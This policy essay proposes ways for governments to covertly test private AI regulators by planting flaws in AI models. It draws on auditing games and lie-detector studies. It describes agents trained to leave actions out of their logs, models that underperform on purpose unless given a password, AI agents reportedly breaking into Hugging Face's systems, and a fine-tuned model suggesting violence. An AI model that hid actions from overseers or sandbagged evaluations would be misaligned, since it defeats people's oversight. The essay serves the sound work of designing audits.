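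Training on labelled examples also has a drawback, which is that it may not prepare a detector for other kinds of lie. The lie detectors had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, with false alarms on 10% of honest answers, they would catch about 98% of the lies in the first case and about 25% in the second. On average, more training examples made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse. An overseer that learns mainly from planted flaws could become very good at finding them while missing other flaws.

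Real investigators may have much less access than these experiments allowed. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that the three outside researchers who investigated had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Any detection rate should therefore be reported with the access the auditor had. An auditor that catches 80% of flaws with full access may catch far fewer if it can do little more than chat with the model.

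### From auditing games to regulators

The auditors in these tests either knew they were being tested or were programs built for a test, so the tests were in effect announced. Bowman had a particular reason to concentrate for two hours because he knew that someone would compare his answers with the truth. An auditor reviewing its fortieth routine model of the year might read fewer transcripts.

Flaws were also far more common than a regulator would expect. About half of TrojAI's models were flawed, as were three of Anthropic's five and all of AuditBench's. The high rate probably made the auditors more willing to report a flaw, and it makes their reports look more reliable. If half of all models are flawed, a detector that catches 73% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones is correct in 88% of its alarms. If one model in 100 is flawed, the same detector is correct in only 7%,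 and a regulator would spend most of its time investigating sound models.

It is harder to judge whether implanted flaws resemble natural ones, because nobody has a large collection of serious natural flaws in language models for comparison. The best reason for doubt is the gap in AuditBench between 85% and 31%. Two ways of implanting the same behaviour produced these different results, so there is little reason to expect an accidental flaw to match either. Fine-tuning also adds a flaw through concentrated training at the end, which can leave traces like the "mercury" phrase, whereas a natural flaw may develop gradually during training. The earlier finding that faults introduced before training behave more like real bugs raises the same doubt, although it concerned much simpler neural networks.

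Planted flaws could be easier to find than natural ones if implanting leaves traces, or harder if the tester deliberately chooses subtle behaviours. The safest use of these models is probably to compare auditors or tools on the same set of flaws, implanted in several ways. An auditor that misses blatant sabotage in every version has a problem, whatever natural flaws look like. A government can infer much less from a score of 58% about how many natural flaws the same auditor would find.

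None of the tests measured a regulator's decision. TrojAI's detectors produced suspicion scores, and AuditBench's agent produced lists of guesses. Bowman's wish to block a release came closest, but he was judging his own company's models in an exercise, with no real release at stake. A private regulator would have to tell a paying client that it could not release a model that might have been very expensive to train. The regulator could find the sabotage as well as Bowman did and still give way when the client objected.

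## How a government could test private AI regulators this way

No government appears to have covertly given a private regulator a flawed AI model to test it, and no scholar appears to have published a plan for doing so. The closest proposals would have government judge private regulators on performance, but they don't explain how government would find out what the regulators missed. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, wants federal agencies to step in when a private evaluator "repeatedly fails to detect significant risks", and suggests cross audits and public performance measures. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, would let government revoke a regulator's licence if its plan proved misleading, if it lost its independence or if its methods became obsolete. They don't mention a measured miss rate.

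Each part of such a test has a precedent. GAO invented a medical device company, Houston's crime laboratory borrows the names of real police officers, and transport employers once had to send drug laboratories specimens from fictitious donors. AI researchers have trained flawed models for auditing games. But nobody has combined these parts to test an AI regulator, so the routes, protocol and costs described here are inferred from these precedents.

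### The law in California and Illinois

California's SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, after AI Frontiers had reported that it failed. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write rules for designating private regulators, which the law calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take into account, among other things, conduct that reasonably calls an IVO's competence into question, which could plausibly include repeatedly missing planted violations.

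SB 813 neither authorises nor forbids covert tests. IVOs must report every year on their methods and funding, but not on how often they miss problems. The law sets no safety outcomes of its own, so a tester would have to plant a flaw that broke the IVO's published standards or some other law. Developers may pay an IVO to assess them but don't have to use one. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Connecticut had enacted its pilot that spring, before SB 813 became law. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs.

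A second California law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. These auditors must register with the same agency from January 1, 2029 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of a violation, but it must give the auditor notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix or contest the problem before removing it from the register. The law does not mention covert tests either, and it seems designed to have the agency respond to complaints rather than look for failures. A tester could file its own result as a complaint, but missing a flaw is not in itself a violation.

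AB 1405 would still help a tester, because auditors must keep the documents behind their results for ten years. An investigator could then check whether staff had noticed a flaw that the final report left out.

The Government Operations Agency might be able to require covert tests without a new law. SB 813 lets it set the requirements for applicants, and AB 1405 lets it adopt regulations that are reasonably necessary. But a company that failed a test could argue in court that the legislature never approved covert testing, so a clause in the statute allowing it would be safer.

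Illinois has gone further than California in requiring audits, but does less to oversee the auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the largest frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but the act does not mention covert tests and allows fines only against developers. No state body licenses auditors, so Illinois could not revoke the licence of one that failed a covert test.

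### Three ways to plant a flaw

#### A fictitious developer

The tester could invent a company, as GAO did for its test of ethics boards. Only the tester and perhaps a contractor would have to know the company was fake, so nobody in the industry could tip off the regulator.

A government could test the auditors of hiring tools this way. New York City requires a third-party bias audit of automated hiring tools, and many small companies sell them. Chapman (2026), in *The Biased Truth About AI Interviews and AEDTs*, looked at audits from two companies and called the audit behind one advertised tool "woefully flawed". That is one blogger's opinion, but a tester could check whether auditors are careless.

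For example, a tester could set up a website for an invented company and send an auditor data on 2,000 invented applicants. In the data, the tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, but the company's summary lists the rate for women as 36%. An auditor who recalculates the rates will notice the discrepancy. The whole test might cost $30,000.

A fictitious frontier developer would be much less convincing. A private regulator would know nearly all the real ones, because there are so few, and would expect to meet the engineers. Illinois will publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed a required disclosure, so an auditor could look up the name. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also proposes a national register of frontier models. A government could add a fake entry to its own register, but it could not easily invent the company's staff,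 customers and data centres.

Training a frontier model for the test would also be far too expensive. Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $140 million.

The tester could instead fine-tune a large public model and pose as a start-up. A small company might plausibly ask for a voluntary review in California. But the result would show how the private regulator treats an unknown start-up, and the regulator may review a model from OpenAI or Anthropic more carefully.

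#### An altered model from a real developer

A real developer could submit a secretly altered version of one of its own models. The company, its staff and its past products would be genuine, so the regulator would have no false identity to discover.

However, more people would have to know about the test. An executive and a lawyer would probably have to approve it, several engineers would alter the model, and someone would have to answer the regulator's questions. If ten people know and each has a 2% chance of letting it slip, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. With four people, the chance falls to 8%.

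Some of them may also want to warn the regulator. The developer chose its private regulator and pays it, and may be happy with the service. If the regulator lost its licence, the developer would have to find another and perhaps have its models reviewed again. A hint over the phone is easy to give and leaves little evidence. At San Francisco's airport, even the officials who were supposed to supervise the screening company helped to warn its screeners. A developer with a grudge against its regulator could instead make the flaw harder to find than the tester intended.

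The tester can reduce these risks by having its own engineers alter the model on the developer's computers, so that few of the developer's staff know what the flaw is. It could also describe a different flaw to the developer's executives. If the regulator then started looking for that flaw, the tester would know that someone had leaked the description.

#### Planted records in a real review

The tester could also add a false item to the material the regulator reads about the model, without changing the model itself. The item might be a transcript in which the model breaks a rule, or a safety test result copied from another model. One or two people at the developer would have to know, and the preparation might take a few days.

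This would suit the Illinois audits, which check whether a developer has complied with the act and its own safety framework. Auditors there will probably spend more time reviewing documents than questioning the model.

A planted record could be exposed if it contradicts other records. An engineer might also truthfully tell the auditor that she never ran the test it describes. The tester should still count this as a catch, because asking the engineer is good auditing.

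The main danger is that a planted record could affect the regulator's decision about a real model. A planted violation is relatively safe, because if the regulator misses it and approves the model, the tester can remove the record and the approval is still sound. A planted pass is riskier because it could hide a real problem, so the tester should use one only when it already has the genuine result and that result is satisfactory.

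False records and altered models both create a legal problem for the developer. Illinois bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and can fine the largest ones up to $1 million for a first violation. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption might cover a developer helping with a state test, but a sensible developer would want written confirmation that it does.

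The table compares the three routes, with rough guesses for the costs.

| | Fictitious developer | Altered model from a real developer | Planted record in a real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know | The tester and any contractors | The tester and about four to ten people at the developer | The tester and one or two people at the developer |
| What could give it away | No history, staff or official listing | A tip-off, or traces of the alteration | Conflicts with other records or with what staff remember |
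| Likely cost | About $30,000 for a hiring tool, and over $100 million to train a frontier model | $100,000 to $500,000, including the regulator's fee | A few thousand dollars |
| What it tests | A whole review of an unknown client | A whole review of a normal client | Reading and cross-checking |

### A worked example

Suppose a state testing office wants to test Northgate, the invented private regulator from the sample-size examples. Alder, an invented developer that sells an AI agent that writes software, agrees to help. Northgate's published standard requires such agents to record everything they do in a log that users can read.

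#### Choosing and confirming the flaw

The office decides to plant an agent that sometimes leaves an action out of its log. The agent does this only in long tasks and only with trivial actions, such as renaming a temporary file. If the altered agent escaped, its users would have slightly incomplete logs. But the flaw clearly breaks Northgate's rule and resembles a serious one, in which an agent hides harmful actions from the people overseeing it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* lists hidden objectives an AI model might have, including covert actions that appear only under a specific condition.

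The office's engineers train the flaw into a copy of the agent, using examples of long tasks with incomplete logs. They then have to check for side effects. Hadfield mentions a public model that began to suggest hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse after researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code. A flaw that spread like this would no longer be harmless, and Northgate might catch the model because of the side effects rather than the planted flaw.

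To confirm the flaw, the engineers run the altered agent and the original on 1,000 long tasks that they kept out of the training. They want the altered agent to leave something out in about 10% of tasks and the original to leave nothing out. A much rarer flaw might never appear during Northgate's review. If Northgate normally runs 60 long tasks, it has a 99.8% chance of seeing a flaw that appears in 10% of tasks, but only a 45% chance of seeing one that appears in 1%.

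Northgate also needs enough access to find the flaw. It can compare the log with the files the agent changed, but only if Alder lets it see those files. The Foundation for American Innovation says most third-party auditors can only send a model questions. If Northgate's contract allows only that, a miss would show that the contract is inadequate, and the office should say so in its report.

#### Adding a sound control

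The engineers make a second copy of the agent and train it on the same number of long tasks, this time with complete logs. If Northgate objects to both copies because it sees signs of recent training, the office will know that Northgate reacted to the training rather than the flaw.

The UK's AI Security Institute used a similar method in an auditing game with five models. Some underperformed on evaluations unless the input contained a password, while others were decoys. Either kind could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, so the auditors could not identify the underperforming models just by picking the ones that seemed odd.

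Before either copy goes to Northgate, the office writes down the flaw, the rule it breaks and what will count as catching it. The office gives this record to someone outside the office so that nobody can change it afterwards.

#### Submitting the models safely

Alder submits the flawed copy in March and the sound one in September, each as a minor update to its existing agent. Developers often make minor updates, so these should not attract attention. Alder pays Northgate's normal fee, and the state later reimburses Alder. Like the police officers who help Houston's laboratory, the Alder employee who handles Northgate's questions knows about the test and has prepared answers.

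The copies are nearly as valuable to a thief as the original agent because they contain almost the same weights, so they stay on Alder's secure computers, where Northgate's staff examine them. Illinois already lets developers require on-site review, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for some sensitive information.

Someone at Alder might also release the flawed copy by mistake. To prevent this, the office records a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code calculated from the file. Alder's release system blocks any file with either fingerprint, and Alder deletes both copies after the test.

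#### Scoring the result

The office scores separately whether Northgate notices the flaw, reports it and acts on it. Suppose a Northgate analyst finds that log entries are missing from 5 of 60 tasks and records this in her notes. Her supervisor blames a software glitch and leaves the finding out of the final report, and Northgate approves the update. The office scores the flaw as noticed but neither reported nor acted on.

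After several years, the office has run 12 such tests. Northgate noticed the flaw in 10 of them, reported it in 7 and required Alder to fix it in 6. If only reported flaws count as detected, the detection rate is 58%. Better testing tools would help with the two flaws that Northgate never noticed, but its analysts noted three others that it never reported. Northgate should probably start by changing how supervisors deal with unexplained findings.

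Northgate should be able to dispute each miss before the office finalizes it. Northgate might show that the flaw never appeared in the version it received, and the office would then have to check the files again, as Houston's laboratory did with its PCP cigarette.

#### Ending the test

The office has to cancel Northgate's approval before anyone relies on it. The simplest way is to make every approval by every private regulator take effect three working days after it is issued. If the delay applied only to tests, regulators could identify them. During the delay, the office tells Northgate's chief executive that the update was a test and cancels the approval in writing.

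Northgate might instead find the flaw and want to warn Alder's customers. It needs an official it can call first, who will say whether the model is a test only after Northgate has put its finding in writing. If the official answered sooner, Northgate could call about every model and learn which ones to take seriously.

The test will also take up Northgate's time. If six people spend two weeks on each update, at $5,000 per person per week, a review costs $60,000. Three flawed copies and one control a year would cost $240,000, which the state should pay. The tests could still delay releases, so the office should postpone a test if Northgate has a long queue. But it shouldn't test only in quiet weeks, because Northgate's staff would soon notice the pattern.

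### Consent and authority

A private regulator can agree to covert tests in general without knowing about any particular one. Its licence could, for example, require it to accept up to four covert tests a year, and specify who may run them and what happens afterwards. The regulator would know that it might be tested, but this matters little if the government keeps running the tests.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota showed what can happen without such an agreement. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu used false names to send the developers of Linux, a free operating system that runs much of the internet, several small patches with hidden security flaws. They wanted to see whether the maintainers, who review changes to Linux, would notice. They later said they pointed out each flaw as soon as a maintainer seemed ready to accept the patch. They did not ask anyone at Linux for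 permission, and they sought a ruling from their university's ethics board only afterwards. The board decided the study was not human-subjects research.

In April 2021, another member of their group submitted more faulty patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected a second experiment, which the group denied, and banned the whole university from contributing. The university suspended the research. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. Linux developers then went back over 435 earlier patches from the university and found 39 that still needed fixing.

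The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that the maintainers had rejected or ignored all the invalid patches from the experiment. The maintainers passed the test, but it angered them and gave them a great deal of extra work.

Wu and Lu said they could not ask for permission because the maintainers would then have looked out for flawed patches. That is true if they had asked to run a test the following week, but they could have asked Linux's leaders to approve tests at some point over the next two years. The leaders could also have kept a list of the planted patches. They would then have known that the second batch was not part of the experiment when it arrived, and might not have needed to review the university's earlier work.

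A government is more justified in testing a private regulator than two academics were in testing Linux, because the regulator has asked the government for a licence. The government may sometimes have good reason to test without agreement, such as when it suspects fraud or when the auditors have no licence, as in Illinois. It would then need clear legal authority, because the body it tests might accuse it of fraud. Coast, the ethics board that approved GAO's fake study, made that accusation against GAO.

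A private regulator's consent doesn't cover the developer that submits the altered model. A government could rely on volunteers, but they would tend to be the developers that already cooperate most with their regulators. The government would do better to require all large developers to take part if chosen at random, and to protect them from penalties for false statements they make as part of a test. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, and lawmakers could extend that protection to planted flaws.

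The agency that licenses private regulators probably should not run the tests, because a bad result would also make the agency look bad. A state auditor would be more independent. The law should also say who must receive the results and by when. Homeland Security restricted one airport-screening finding so tightly that TSA's leaders could not see it.

### Using the results

A miss should normally lead to training and another test. The office should not punish an analyst for a single miss, especially if the flaw was hard to find, because staff who fear for their jobs have more reason to look for signs of a test.

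Publishing detection rates could help developers find the most lenient regulator, but the courts could give them a reason to choose a better one. In California, an audit will be relevant but not conclusive if someone sues over harm from an AI model, so if the auditor misses half of all planted flaws, a victim's lawyer could point that out. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill under which verified developers would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise, which the regulator's poor detection rate could help to do. Insurers might also offer lower premiums to developers that use a more effective regulator.

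A dozen planted flaws are too few to rank regulators reliably, so the office could at first publish one combined figure for all the regulators and give each its own results privately.

The government could also tie payments to the tests. The payment scheme in *Both eyes open* requires evidence of misses, which planted flaws would provide. By Rahman's arithmetic, if a fifth of Northgate's cases were planted, each catch would have to be worth at least five times the cost of a check, so at least $300,000 if a check costs $60,000. Any fines for misses should not go to the testing office, because it would then gain from planting flaws that nobody could find.

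Before taking away a licence, the licensing agency should investigate Northgate's real reviews as well as the planted violations it missed, and give it a hearing. Frazier describes a case in which a federal appeals court found that FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers, probably could not expel a member before a government agency had reviewed the merits. If a government hires a contractor to run its covert tests, the government should likewise make the licensing decision itself.

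A bad result also raises doubts about the models Northgate has already approved. The agency should have another regulator re-examine the riskiest of them, and help Northgate's clients move elsewhere if Northgate closes as Coast did.

### Alternatives and objections

#### Announced tests

An announced test avoids most of these difficulties. The office could give the same ten models to every private regulator, tell them some are flawed, and compare their answers. The test would not need a cooperative developer or false records, and it could use more dangerous flaws because the models would never leave a secure site. A government could sensibly require applicants to pass such a test before receiving a licence.

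To find out whether a regulator works as hard on an ordinary review as it does when it knows it is being tested, the office could plant similar flaws in announced and covert tests. If Northgate catches 90% of them in announced tests and 50% in covert ones, its staff have the skill to find the flaws but don't always use it. If it catches 50% in both, it needs better methods.

#### Re-examining real reviews

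Critics might say that a government could get the same information more cheaply by having someone repeat a sample of Northgate's real reviews. This would require no deception and would test Northgate on real flaws. In Gujarat, repeat measurements were part of a package of changes that made pollution auditors much more honest.

Re-examination is cheaper if violations are common enough. If repeating a review costs c and a share b of cases contain a violation, a tester will spend an average of c/b for each real violation it finds. Suppose 30% of bias audits of hiring tools contain a serious error and repeating an audit costs $5,000. The tester would spend about $17,000 for each error, which is less than the $30,000 cost of a fictitious company.

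Now suppose that one frontier model in 100 has a serious flaw, and that repeating a full review costs $300,000. The tester would have to repeat 1,000 reviews to come across ten flaws, which would cost $300 million and, at a dozen models a year, take 83 years. The second reviewer might also miss some of the flaws. Planting ten flaws at $500,000 each would cost $5 million. Re-examination is therefore better for common errors that someone can check reliably, and planting is better for rare flaws that are hard to find.

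Even for frontier models, re-examining a few reviews a year would be useful because it could reveal kinds of flaws that the tester had not thought to plant.

#### Learning the test set

Private regulators will learn what testers tend to plant. Northgate's staff will remember the incomplete logs, and some will later work for other regulators. They may start to check logs very carefully while neglecting problems that have never appeared in a test.

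The tester can limit this by using some new kinds of flaw every year and keeping their results separate. If Northgate catches nine of ten familiar flaws but only five of ten new ones, the second figure better predicts how it would handle an unexpected problem. Learning can be useful, since incomplete logs are a real problem and regulators ought to check for them. But the tester will eventually run out of new ideas, so old results should count for less.

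#### Trust

Covert tests could also damage the relationship between private regulators and developers. A regulator needs developers to explain their models frankly, and it may become suspicious of them if any could be helping to deceive it. Kroah-Hartman's reaction to the second batch of patches shows how this suspicion can spread to submissions that aren't part of a test.

Yet a private regulator should not trust everything a developer tells it. Brundage and colleagues want the most rigorous audits to be able to rule out serious deception by the developer, although they say this is not yet feasible. An announced programme with a fixed maximum number of tests would damage trust less than an unexplained trick. Planted records damage trust the most because they make a regulator doubt documents it uses in real decisions, so testers should use them sparingly.

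A more serious problem is that staff may assume any flaw they find is a test. Suppose Northgate receives three planted flaws and a dozen real models a year, one real model in 100 has a serious flaw, and Northgate catches 80% of both kinds. About 96% of the serious flaws it finds will then be planted. An analyst who has learned this from experience may not hurry to report the next one.

The best remedy is to ensure that staff gain nothing by guessing which flaws are planted. Northgate should have to treat every flaw as real until the testing office says otherwise. The office should count a planted flaw as caught only if Northgate has acted on it, so Northgate would fail if it dismissed the flaw as "probably a test".
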